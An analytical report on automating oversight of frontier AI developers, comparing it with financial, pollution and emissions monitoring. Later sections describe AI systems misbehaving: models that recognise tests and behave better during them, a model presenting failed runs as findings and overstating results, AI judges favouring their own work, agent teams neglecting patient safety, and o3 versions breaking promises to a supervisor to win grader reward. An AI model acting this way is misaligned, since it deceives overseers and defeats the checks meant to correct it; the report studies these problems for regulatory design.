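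TD Bank's software might have looked adequate if someone had measured it only on the transactions it examined. A regulator therefore needs to know what share of all activity a monitor covers before assessing the monitor's accuracy. METR's estimate of the gap in OpenAI's internal monitoring is a measurement of coverage. It also matters which activity is missing. A 6% gap would be a modest problem if the missing activity were random, but a serious one if it involved the most powerful unreleased model.

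The case also shows why a regulator shouldn't treat a drop in alerts as a success. A company can reduce its alerts by behaving better, raising the threshold or disconnecting a data source. Only the coverage figures and the settings would show which it had done.

### Has machine learning helped?

Older monitoring software follows fixed rules, such as raising an alert if cash deposits exceed a certain amount in a week. By January 2022, FINRA had moved most of its surveillance for market manipulation to deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022) explains that staff turned trading data into charts that a person could recognise as suspicious, and trained the networks on those.

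The team had three difficulties that an AI regulator should also expect. Some kinds of manipulation had too few known cases to learn from, so the team had to search for more or construct them. The team also had no written rule to compare the code with, which made it harder to tell whether a model was working. And when the new audit trail replaced the older data, the models' results changed and the team had to adjust the models. An AI developer that redesigned its logs could disrupt a monitor in the same way.

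People at FINRA still reviewed everything the models flagged. The team described gains in flexibility, chart clarity and efficiency, which are difficult to compare with an error rate. Jarvis (2025), in *FINRA Incorporates AI Into Surveillance, Risk Reviews*, reported that FINRA's top executive had described extensive use of AI in market surveillance.

When Google Cloud launched its anti-money-laundering product in 2023, it said that HSBC had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity while cutting the number of alerts by more than 60%. These figures come from the company selling the software and a bank that helped to develop it. "Confirmed" means that the bank's staff, rather than a court, agreed with the software.

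Independent researchers have a similar problem deciding what counts as correct. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, to train a model to predict which transactions the bank would report to the authorities. They found that it did better than the bank's existing approach. A model trained this way can learn to imitate good investigators but also to ignore whatever they usually miss.

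Some of the clearest measurements of SupTech, the software that regulators use, come from simulations. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, reported on Project Aurora in 2023. Software that analysed payments from several institutions together found up to three times as many laundering networks as rules applied at each bank separately, with up to 80% fewer false positives. In Project Hertha (2025), a joint experiment with the Bank of England, analysis across a payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts than they would have found alone, and 26% more when the criminal behaviour was new. Both projects used artificial data, in which the simulated criminals behaved as the designers expected.

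Machine learning has probably reduced the number of pointless alerts, and pooling data across institutions looks promising. But neither the vendors' counts of alerts nor the simulations, which use fictional criminals, show that the software has reduced money laundering.

### The arithmetic of rare breaches

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if real breaches are rare. Suppose a monitor examines one million log items a day, of which 10 are real breaches. It detects 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

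The monitor catches 9 of the 10 breaches. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 items, which produces about 1,000 false alerts. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts are real, or fewer than one in a hundred, because the base rate, the share of all items that are breaches, is one in 100,000.

If a person takes 15 minutes to review each alert, a day's alerts take about 252 hours to review, which is a full day's work for 32 people, every day of the year. The table shows how this workload changes with the false-positive rate, assuming the monitor still catches 9 breaches a day.

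| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 2,502 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 27 hours |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 50% | 4.5 hours |

For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only 9 false alerts a day. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or one error in every 111,000 harmless items, which is about 1/111 of the rate in the example. A monitor with a false-positive rate of roughly 3%, like that of Rahman and Tajdari's chip classifier, would raise about 30,000 false alerts a day.

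The operator could raise the threshold for an alert, but the monitor, which already misses one breach a day in the example, would normally miss more. Hiring more reviewers has limits too, because someone who has dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may dismiss the next one without looking properly, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some of the training environments its software had flagged.

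#### Reducing the load

A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose another AI system examines the 1,009 alerts in more detail, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 8 real alerts and 10 false ones would remain, which a person could review in under five hours. But this works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both misread the same kind of log entry, the second check would keep many of the false alerts and could dismiss alerts about the most important breaches.

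Watching fewer things also helps. A company might put 400 models into internal use in a month, three of them untested. A monitor with the same error rates, checking only those 400 models, would catch 2.7 of the three on average and raise about 0.4 false alerts. Nearly nine in ten of its alerts would be real, because the base rate is now three in 400 instead of one in 100,000.

This is a good reason to begin with short lists of important events, such as deployments, changes to safeguards and access to model weights. A regulator could keep the larger logs for investigations, much as police search bank reports once they have a suspect.

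Software can also group alerts that have the same cause. If an engineer gives a model the wrong name and 600 test records no longer match, reviewers need one alert about the name instead of 600 alerts about missing tests.

### When repair can't keep up

A true alert is useful only if someone can act on it. In software security, AI has recently been finding problems faster than people fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's November 2026 article "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" reported on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

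The count may understate progress, because some of the flaws were probably reported recently and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. Knowing about a flaw can help even before there is a fix, since users may be able to switch off the affected feature. But a long list of unrepaired flaws also helps attackers, and it grows quickly. If a monitor finds 20 real problems a day and staff can repair five, more than 5,000 will be waiting after a year.

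A frontier developer has more money and staff than most software maintainers, and it controls the systems it has to fix. It may still fall behind if each repair requires retraining a model or rerunning a week of tests. Regulators should ask how long serious problems stay open as well as how many the monitor finds. If the backlog keeps growing, the company may need to slow its deployments until its staff can catch up.

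### How far the comparison goes

Financial surveillance resembles the proposed monitoring of AI developers. In both, software has to search many ordinary records for a few serious breaches, much of the evidence comes from the supervised companies, and the rules on penalties affect what those companies report.

Financial records are easier to check than an AI developer's, because a trade involves a buyer, a seller and usually an exchange. If one broker falsifies its report, the report may conflict with someone else's. When an AI developer's staff start using a new model, no outside party is involved. If the developer rents computing power, however, the cloud provider has its own record of that.

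FINRA can spot unusual behavior by comparing a firm with thousands of others. With perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, each using its own tools and definitions, a regulator has little idea of what is normal. It can compensate by getting to know each company well. An inspector who understands a developer's deployment system can resolve its alerts much faster than someone unfamiliar with it.

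It is hard to measure how well a monitor works when breaches are rare. Suppose a company has three confirmed breaches in a year and its monitor catches all of them. The monitor could still be poor, because one that catches only 37% of breaches has about a 5% chance of catching three in a row. The regulator could learn more by secretly planting harmless test breaches, such as a dummy model with no test record, and counting how many the monitor finds. As with faults planted in models, a monitor that finds the planted breaches might still miss real ones.

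The hardest difference to overcome may be that AI monitoring has no agreed measure of harm. Investigators can often put a figure on insider trading, such as the compliance analyst's $471,000, and use it to decide which cases come first. A skipped safety test has no obvious dollar value, since skipping it may have made no difference or may have left a dangerous ability undetected. Staff would have to rank the alert by rough signs, such as how capable the model is, how many people or agents can use it, and whether the company can still withdraw it.

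Financial enforcement can also work in many cases even when it comes late. A court can order a trader to give back the profits years afterwards, and that prospect deters others. But if a model has already helped someone cause a catastrophe, a fine cannot undo the harm. For the few alerts that could involve harm on that scale, pausing the deployment before investigating would make sense, even though most of those pauses would prove unnecessary.

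## How monitored companies could game the system

Companies can adapt once they know what a monitor looks for, but false-alarm calculations assume that breaches happen at a fixed rate, whatever the monitor checks. Companies can adapt in four broad ways, only one of which a regulator wants.

| Response | What a frontier developer might do | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the measure without its purpose | Run a required safety test in its quickest and easiest form | The records are accurate, but they say little about the model |
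| Move the activity out of view | Let staff use an untested model on a system that the monitor doesn't cover | The log is accurate but incomplete |
| Corrupt the data | Change the date on a test record | The log is false |
| Comply honestly | Finish the tests before anyone uses the model | The log is accurate and the model has passed its tests |

A company can also move activity out of view by splitting a training run to stay under a reporting threshold. It can combine these responses, for example by hiding an activity and then lying about it when a regulator asks.

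No outside monitor watches AI developers continuously, so nobody has measured how often they would cheat one. The best evidence comes from company filings, air pollution and car emissions, where researchers have compared official data with a second source.

### Writing for a machine reader

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. If a government judges schools by exam results, teachers may stop teaching whatever the exam leaves out. Similarly, a monitor that scores safety reports could lead the people who write them to neglect whatever it doesn't score.

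Companies listed on American stock markets already write partly for software, because investors use programs to read their annual and quarterly reports. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied about 360,000 of these reports from 2003 to 2016. They counted a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler or from an address that fetched more than 50 companies' filings in a day. By this measure, machines' share of downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

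Their main test uses two lists of negative words: an old Harvard list based on ordinary English, and a finance-specific list that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011. Investors' programs soon began to use the finance list. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on words from the finance list but not on words from the Harvard list. Before then, their use of both lists had followed much the same trend as at other companies. If these companies had just had less bad news to report, words from both lists should have become rarer.

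The effect was small. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of the study, puts it at 0.1 percentage points of the total word count for each standard deviation increase in the share of machine downloads, or about 50 words in a 50,000-word report. The study doesn't show that the change misled investors, and some other changes were helpful, such as laying out tables so that software could read them.

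In the later version of the study, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that the shift away from negative words was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and weaker at those with a higher risk of lawsuits. This suggests that companies weigh the benefits of changing their wording against the risks. The study also used the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, as a second test, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on simple word lists.

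An AI developer could reword a safety report until the monitor stopped flagging it, so a monitor should rely mainly on the test records themselves.

In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier thinks Goodhart's law mostly doesn't undermine automated compliance, because the law applies when people gain something by hitting a target, whereas compliance software would just collect information about what a company already does. O'Keefe expects the problem wherever there are measures, and says AI systems might exploit them more aggressively than people do. He also thinks regulators could use AI to find a rule's weaknesses while drafting it.

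O'Keefe seems closer to right about the risk, because a company gains from hitting the target whenever it could be fined for missing it. Frazier's reply is more convincing for duties that cost little to meet honestly, since a company then has little to gain from gaming them.

### Clean air one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency enforces limits on particles in outdoor air. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites measure on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

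The satellite recorded 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% where recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero where the air had recently been good. The gap disappeared when a monitoring site closed, and it did not appear around sites that took measurements every day. The monitoring schedule is the most likely explanation, since it is hard to think of anything else that follows a six-day cycle.

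Local governments, which face penalties when a county breaks the limit, may have played a part. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less. These warnings aren't fraud and may well clean the air for a day, but if cities issue them mainly on monitored days, the official average will understate the pollution people breathe. Even an average error of 1.6% matters, because the measurements were least accurate near the limit, where they determine whether a county is breaking the law.

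A simpler way to avoid a bad reading is to switch off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 American air monitors tended to shut down when local governments expected bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI regulator could similarly check whether outages in a developer's logs tend to happen just before a release or during a large training run.

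### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests than on the road. In 2006, its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, but they couldn't make one that both met the limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to enough customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they instead wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test, whose driving pattern was public. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

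Repeating the laboratory test more often would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published a study showing that some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits them with raising the questions that led regulators to the software. Volkswagen spent about 18 months giving regulators misleading technical explanations before it admitted the truth in September 2015.

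Volkswagen also made the cheating more precise during 2014, with an update that used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise a test. It told regulators and customers that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems. A monitor that accepts a developer's description of an update as "minor" could be deceived in the same way.

Models that recognise tests could behave better during them even if nobody at the company intended it. An AI developer therefore might not need to write a defeat device, and it would have little reason to question the good results.

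### Automation and false data

Chinese city officials used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which considered pollution when deciding whom to promote. Around 2013, the central government began having monitoring stations transmit their readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared the readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's switch.

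Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35%. Satellite measurements did not, and the stations were still using the same equipment, so the earlier reports must have been too low. The problem varied a lot between cities. Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 of them separately and found clear signs of underreporting in 33.

Before the switch, officials could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The new system sent readings directly to the central government and raised an alert when neighbouring stations gave conflicting readings. It also required at least 20 hours of data for a daily average, up from 12, which made it harder to drop bad hours. A regulator could apply the same rules to a developer's logs, and this study is probably the best evidence that doing so would reduce false reporting.

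Some cheating continued, though. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes local officials spraying water near the sensors and, in the city of Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the equipment that draws in air. In 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It chose which firm would monitor each city and paid the firms itself, so that no city paid its own monitor.

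Cities then began giving their monitors other work. The share of cities that had a contract with their assigned firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but the satellite measurements didn't change. Local authorities also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometres of a station.

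Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in cities with these contracts, collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's effect. An AI developer could put similar pressure on an independent auditor by offering it a valuable consulting contract, even if someone else paid for the audit.

#### When the company owns the instrument

Continuous monitoring gave mixed results at Chinese power plants, which install and run the monitors in their own smokestacks. In July 2014, tighter limits that varied by region replaced the uniform sulphur dioxide limit of 400 milligrams per cubic metre. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the smokestack readings with satellite data around 35 plants that were relatively isolated from others.

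| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall in smokestack readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 200 | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Highly polluted and populous | 50 | 51% | Close to zero |

In the less polluted regions, most plants seem to have met the new limit by cutting their emissions. In the regions with the strictest limit, the reported fall is hard to believe. If sulphur dioxide from the smokestacks had halved, the satellite should have recorded at least some of the change.

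These results don't prove fraud, because the sample was small and the satellite data covered everything within 35 kilometres of each plant, including other sources of pollution. Plants in the strictest regions also reported exceeding the new limit about half the time, which would be unlikely if they could freely invent their numbers. Still, the results suggest that a stricter rule can make people more likely to falsify data when they control the instrument. A developer that runs its own logging software is in much the same position as the power plants.

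False evidence could also come from a company hired to help with compliance. Anonymous former customers have accused one compliance start-up of fabricating security audit reports for hundreds of clients, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. They allege that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors. The accusation remains unproven, but a regulator that receives reports from several developers can easily check for this kind of fabrication by using software to find passages that describe supposedly different tests in the same words.

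### When a fine is too small to deter

A company that cares only about money will comply when:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

A breach counts as detected here only if the monitor flags it and the state then proves it and collects the fine, so the true chance of detection will be lower than the rate at which the monitor flags breaches.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Suppose that early access to a new model saves a company $200,000 a day in staff time. Letting staff use the model two days before its tests finish would gain the company $400,000. A $1 million fine would deter this if the chance of detection were above 40%.

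The gain is larger if skipping tests gets a product to market sooner. Suppose a new model will add 10% to a company's annual revenue, and skipping tests lets the company release it two weeks earlier. The gain is about $1.9 million for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and about $38 million for one with annual revenue of $10 billion.

| Breach | Gain | Detection needed with a $1 million fine | Detection needed with a $3 million fine |
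|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use a model two days early | $400,000 | 40% | 13% |
| Company with $500 million in revenue skips two weeks of tests | $1.9 million | Impossible | 64% |
| Company with $10 billion in revenue skips two weeks of tests | $38 million | Impossible | Impossible |

An entry of "impossible" in the table means the breach would pay even if the monitor caught it every time. The gains are illustrative. Revenue overstates profit because running a model costs money, but a company in a close race might value a two-week lead at far more than the sales it brings.

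A fine that scales with a company's turnover would work better. At the EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover, the smaller company could lose $15 million and the larger one $300 million. Either would then be deterred if it expected about a 13% chance of detection.

Taking away the gain would also help. If the state could fine the larger company $1 million and also make it give up the $38 million, perfect monitoring would deter the breach. But the company would still profit on average if the chance of detection were below about 97%.

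Volkswagen had the opposite problem: the penalty was enormous, but the company presumably thought it would never face it. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported an estimate that the scandal cost $21 billion in total, including repairs and buybacks, or about $36,000 for each affected car in the United States. If managers had put the chance of discovery at 5%, though, the expected cost would have been about $1,800 a car. Better monitoring could have changed that calculation, but it would do much less to deter an AI developer that can easily afford the fine.

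On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced consumer-protection lawsuits against SpaceX and other companies behind the Grok chatbot. The states allege that the companies called their safeguards effective while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). If courts accept this approach, a developer that misleads the public about its safety testing could face penalties beyond those in the AI laws.

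The people who decide to cheat may also weigh the risks differently from the company. A manager who delays a launch might lose a bonus, whereas the company would pay any fine for cheating. Personal liability can change this. A grand jury indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees on the day the Justice Department announced the company's plea agreement.

### Random checks

American cities could prepare for pollution measurements because they knew the dates. If the EPA had picked one day in six at random, it would have taken as many measurements, but cities would have had to keep the air clean every day to be sure of a good result.

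Suppose an AI developer uses an untested model for ten days. If it knows when the inspectors are coming, it can stop using the model on those days and have almost no chance of being caught. If there is instead a one-in-six chance of a surprise inspection each day, the chance of at least one inspection during the ten days is about 84%. For a breach that lasts a single day, the chance is only 17%.

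Random checks can cost more to organise, which is partly why the EPA chose a fixed calendar. The agency estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day, compared with about $21,000 on the six-day schedule. Software can check a deployment log every night for very little, so there is no need to check only a sample of dates. Random timing is more useful for expensive work, such as staff interviews or rerunning a large safety test.

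Inspectors also have to use their powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and that country cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has yet used this right. A company might reasonably ignore the threat of surprise inspections if none ever took place, so a law could require a minimum number of them each year.

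### Secret criteria and fair notice

Volkswagen's software recognised a published test, and companies avoided words from a published list. Both tactics would have been harder if the criteria had been secret. But it is unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule it could not have known, and secret rules would also make it harder for honest companies to comply.

Learner drivers know the rules of the road before their test but not the route the examiner will choose. To make gaming harder, an AI regulator could similarly publish each duty and the kinds of record it will examine, while keeping the inspection dates and individual test questions secret. It could also hide the threshold at which a suspicious log entry goes to a person for review. But the threshold for breaking the law should be public, and a company accused of a breach should be able to see and challenge the evidence.

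Checks on precisely defined duties need little secrecy. If a developer learns that the monitor compares test dates with deployment dates and starts finishing its tests earlier, the monitoring has worked. Secrecy matters more for tests of a model's behaviour, because a company that knew the questions could train the model for those questions alone.

Secret checks also become less effective over time. Cao and colleagues point out that people can often work out at least part of an algorithm's rules by observing or reverse-engineering it. A developer that received alerts every night would probably learn what triggered them, so the regulator would have to keep replacing its test questions. A secret check may also contain a mistake that nobody outside the regulator can spot. An independent reviewer with access to the criteria could look for such mistakes without revealing the criteria to the companies.

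A regulator can also announce that it has new checks without describing them fully. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers it was adding tests for defeat devices, as reported in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The announcement gave carmakers fair warning, since the devices were already illegal.

### Comparing independent sources

Most of the pollution studies relied on satellite measurements, which the suspected cheats couldn't influence and which didn't have to be very precise. The satellite in Zou's study took one reading a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, for squares of land 10 kilometres wide. It measured particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, while the official monitors sampled the air near the ground. Enough of these readings could still reveal a gap of less than 2%.

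An AI regulator could use similarly rough sources, such as a cloud provider's bills or complaints from a model's users. It should look hardest where a source disagrees with the company's records and the company is close to a legal limit, since Zou, like Karplus and colleagues, found the largest gaps where the pressure to comply was greatest.

Some regulators may be able to make a company collect the second measurement itself. Volkswagen's settlement requires the company to test cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that exposed the cheating. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be logs of a model's real use. An outsider would still have to check the logs, because a company that had falsified one set of records might falsify another.

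Computing records might show that an internal model exists, but not whether staff skipped a test or ignored a bad result. Employees are likely to be the best source for that.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can explain things that logs don't record, such as why a manager moved a model to a server that the monitor doesn't cover. Scher suggests a reward programme like the SEC's to encourage reports of secret AI projects. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, protects them from retaliation, and has awarded them more than $2 billion since 2010.

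Small fines would make rewards for tips less effective. If New York paid the same 10% to 30% of each fine, a tip leading to a $1 million fine would earn $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a highly paid engineer to risk a career. The same percentages of Volkswagen's $2.8 billion criminal fine would have been $280 million to $840 million. A state could avoid this problem by setting rewards separately from fines, but taxpayers or the companies would have to fund them.

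Regulators also can't count on someone inside the company coming forward. Volkswagen's engineers explained the defeat device to managers in 2012, according to the Justice Department, but regulators started investigating because of measurements that outside researchers published in 2014.

Whistleblowers and automated monitoring would work better together. An employee could tell a regulator that the company deployed a particular model before finishing its tests, and an inspector could then check the deployment log, so the employee wouldn't have to copy confidential files. If the log had no entry for that model, the inspector would know to search the company's servers for it.

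## Whether the AI that monitors can be trusted

A weak monitor benefits a company as much as a false log does. Before relying on an AI monitor, a regulator would need to know whether it is competent, whether it is independent of the company it watches, whether it shares the faults of that company's models, and whether anyone can manipulate it. Each question needs its own answer. For example, an OpenAI model would probably be competent to read OpenAI's logs but wouldn't be independent of OpenAI.

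### Competence

The best language models can match legal experts' scores on short compliance documents fairly well, but a monitor has to work through untidy records with little guidance. The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to that work, giving leading models tasks that its staff do, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment.

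GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment badly, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A monitor that made the same mistake could lose its own connection to a fifth of a company's logs and wrongly report that the company had failed to keep them.

Epoch later tested six newer models, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met its employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A regulator therefore shouldn't choose a monitor based on a general ranking.

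A confident report isn't good evidence of competence either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

All these tasks were more open-ended than matching a deployment log to test records. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. AI therefore seems likely to be ready for narrow checks before it can judge whether a company's explanation is convincing.

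### The supplier dilemma

The most capable models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are among the companies a regulator would want to watch. The main alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so anyone can run it on their own machines.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. At one major release every 110 days, the Chinese model is less than one release behind and the American one is between one and two.

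The real gap may be larger, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which an outside monitor would most need to cover. The gap also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity, which is close to what a monitor does when it searches code for a disabled safeguard.

A lag of a few months hardly matters when the monitor is comparing dates, but it matters more when the monitor has to follow the work of a more capable AI agent.

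| Source of the monitor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored company | Very capable and already connected to the company's systems | The company controls its training |
| A rival developer | About as capable, with a different maker | The rival has a commercial interest in the findings |
| A Chinese open-weight developer | About three months behind, and the regulator can run it privately | Hidden biases are hard to rule out, and governments may refuse to use it |
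| An American open-weight developer | The same control, with fewer political objections | About six months behind |
| A public body that trains its own model | Independent from the start | Expensive, and probably well behind |

Running a Chinese model on a machine with no internet connection would stop it from sending data abroad, but would not rule out a bias introduced in training, such as a tendency to exaggerate American companies' breaches. Outsiders can test for such biases, but the auditing agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark found planted behaviours in only 58% of attempts with its best tool. Amazon Ergo raises fewer of these worries, but it isn't fully independent because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

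A rival's model would be safer to use if the rival supplied the weights and the regulator ran them in a secure enclave, where the rival could not see the records. But the rival would have to trust the enclave to protect the weights, which are the rival's most valuable asset.

A mixture of models is probably the most practical choice. An open-weight model that the regulator controls could check every record, and stronger models from companies other than the one under review could examine the difficult cases.

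### Models that favour their own work

A company's model might judge the company leniently even if nobody planned it, because language models tend to rate their own writing highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study, had models score summaries of articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4 counted as favouring itself if it scored its own summary higher than another model's summary of the same article, such as a 3 for its own and a 2 for Claude 2's. GPT-4 was also much better than the study's two weaker models at recognising its own text, so removing the author's name might not remove the bias.

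AI judges' preference for their own output has grown stronger. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. This preference was one of only three findings that had strengthened, while 22 were classed as expired and 17 as weakened. However, models' preference for research abstracts written by AI had faded and even reversed. Newer models may therefore favour their own work without favouring AI writing in general.

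Hong found a case at Epoch where models preferred their own output to better human work. In other experiments, AI judges also favoured models from their own family, even after researchers accounted for real differences in quality.

These studies measured preferences between pieces of work, which is not a monitor's task. A model that prefers its own writing could still correctly identify the day a test finished. The bias is more likely to matter when a monitor assesses something a related model wrote, such as an explanation of an incident. The bias is also a good reason for another company's model to repeat part of any search like Anthropic's, in which Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude.

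### When two monitors miss the same breach

A second monitor can catch missed breaches, but, as with double-checking alerts, only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The chance that both miss a breach is:

Chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it when the first has

Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of breaches. Of 1,000 breaches, the first misses 100. If the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all breaches escape both. If both monitors miss the same breaches, the second catches none of the 100.

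| How the errors overlap | Breaches missed by both, out of 1,000 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| Second monitor misses 30% of what the first missed | 30 | 3% |
| Second monitor misses half of what the first missed | 50 | 5% |
| Identical | 100 | 10% |

Two models from different companies are unlikely to be fully independent, since they learned from much of the same public text. They may also read the same incomplete log. Suppose 5% of breaches leave no trace in that log, and each monitor misses those plus another 5% at random. Two monitors together would miss about 5.3% of breaches, and a third would lower that only to about 5.0%. A monitor that read different evidence, such as the cloud provider's bills, might help more than a third monitor reading the same log.

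Nobody has run two compliance monitors side by side on a frontier developer's records, so the real overlap in their errors is unknown. A regulator could estimate it by planting 200 harmless test breaches. Each monitor in the example should miss about 20, and if their errors were independent, about two breaches would get past both. If 12 did, the regulator would know the second monitor was adding much less than it seemed to.

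### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Dividing the monitoring among several AI agents can create a weakness. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided a job among eight others. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but the researchers had set the targets so that no program could meet both.

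The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's did. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between teams and a single agent of the five models tested, three points. How a model behaves alone, or in one team task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

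Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours explained 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

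Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were building software rather than monitoring a company, but a team of monitoring agents could easily have the same problem. If one agent reads the deployment log and another reads the test records, each may find its own records in order even though a model went live on Tuesday and finished its tests on Thursday. Only an agent that compares the two could see that something is wrong. Each case should therefore have one agent responsible for it, with access to all the evidence, and planted breaches should be used to test the team as a whole.

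### Pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader (often another program) scores what a model does. The model can learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward instead of what its developers want. These behaviors usually look the same because graders mostly reward what developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed in order to distinguish seeking a grader's reward from following the developer's wishes. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, each copy had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor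 and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of these beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training that taught the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 points.

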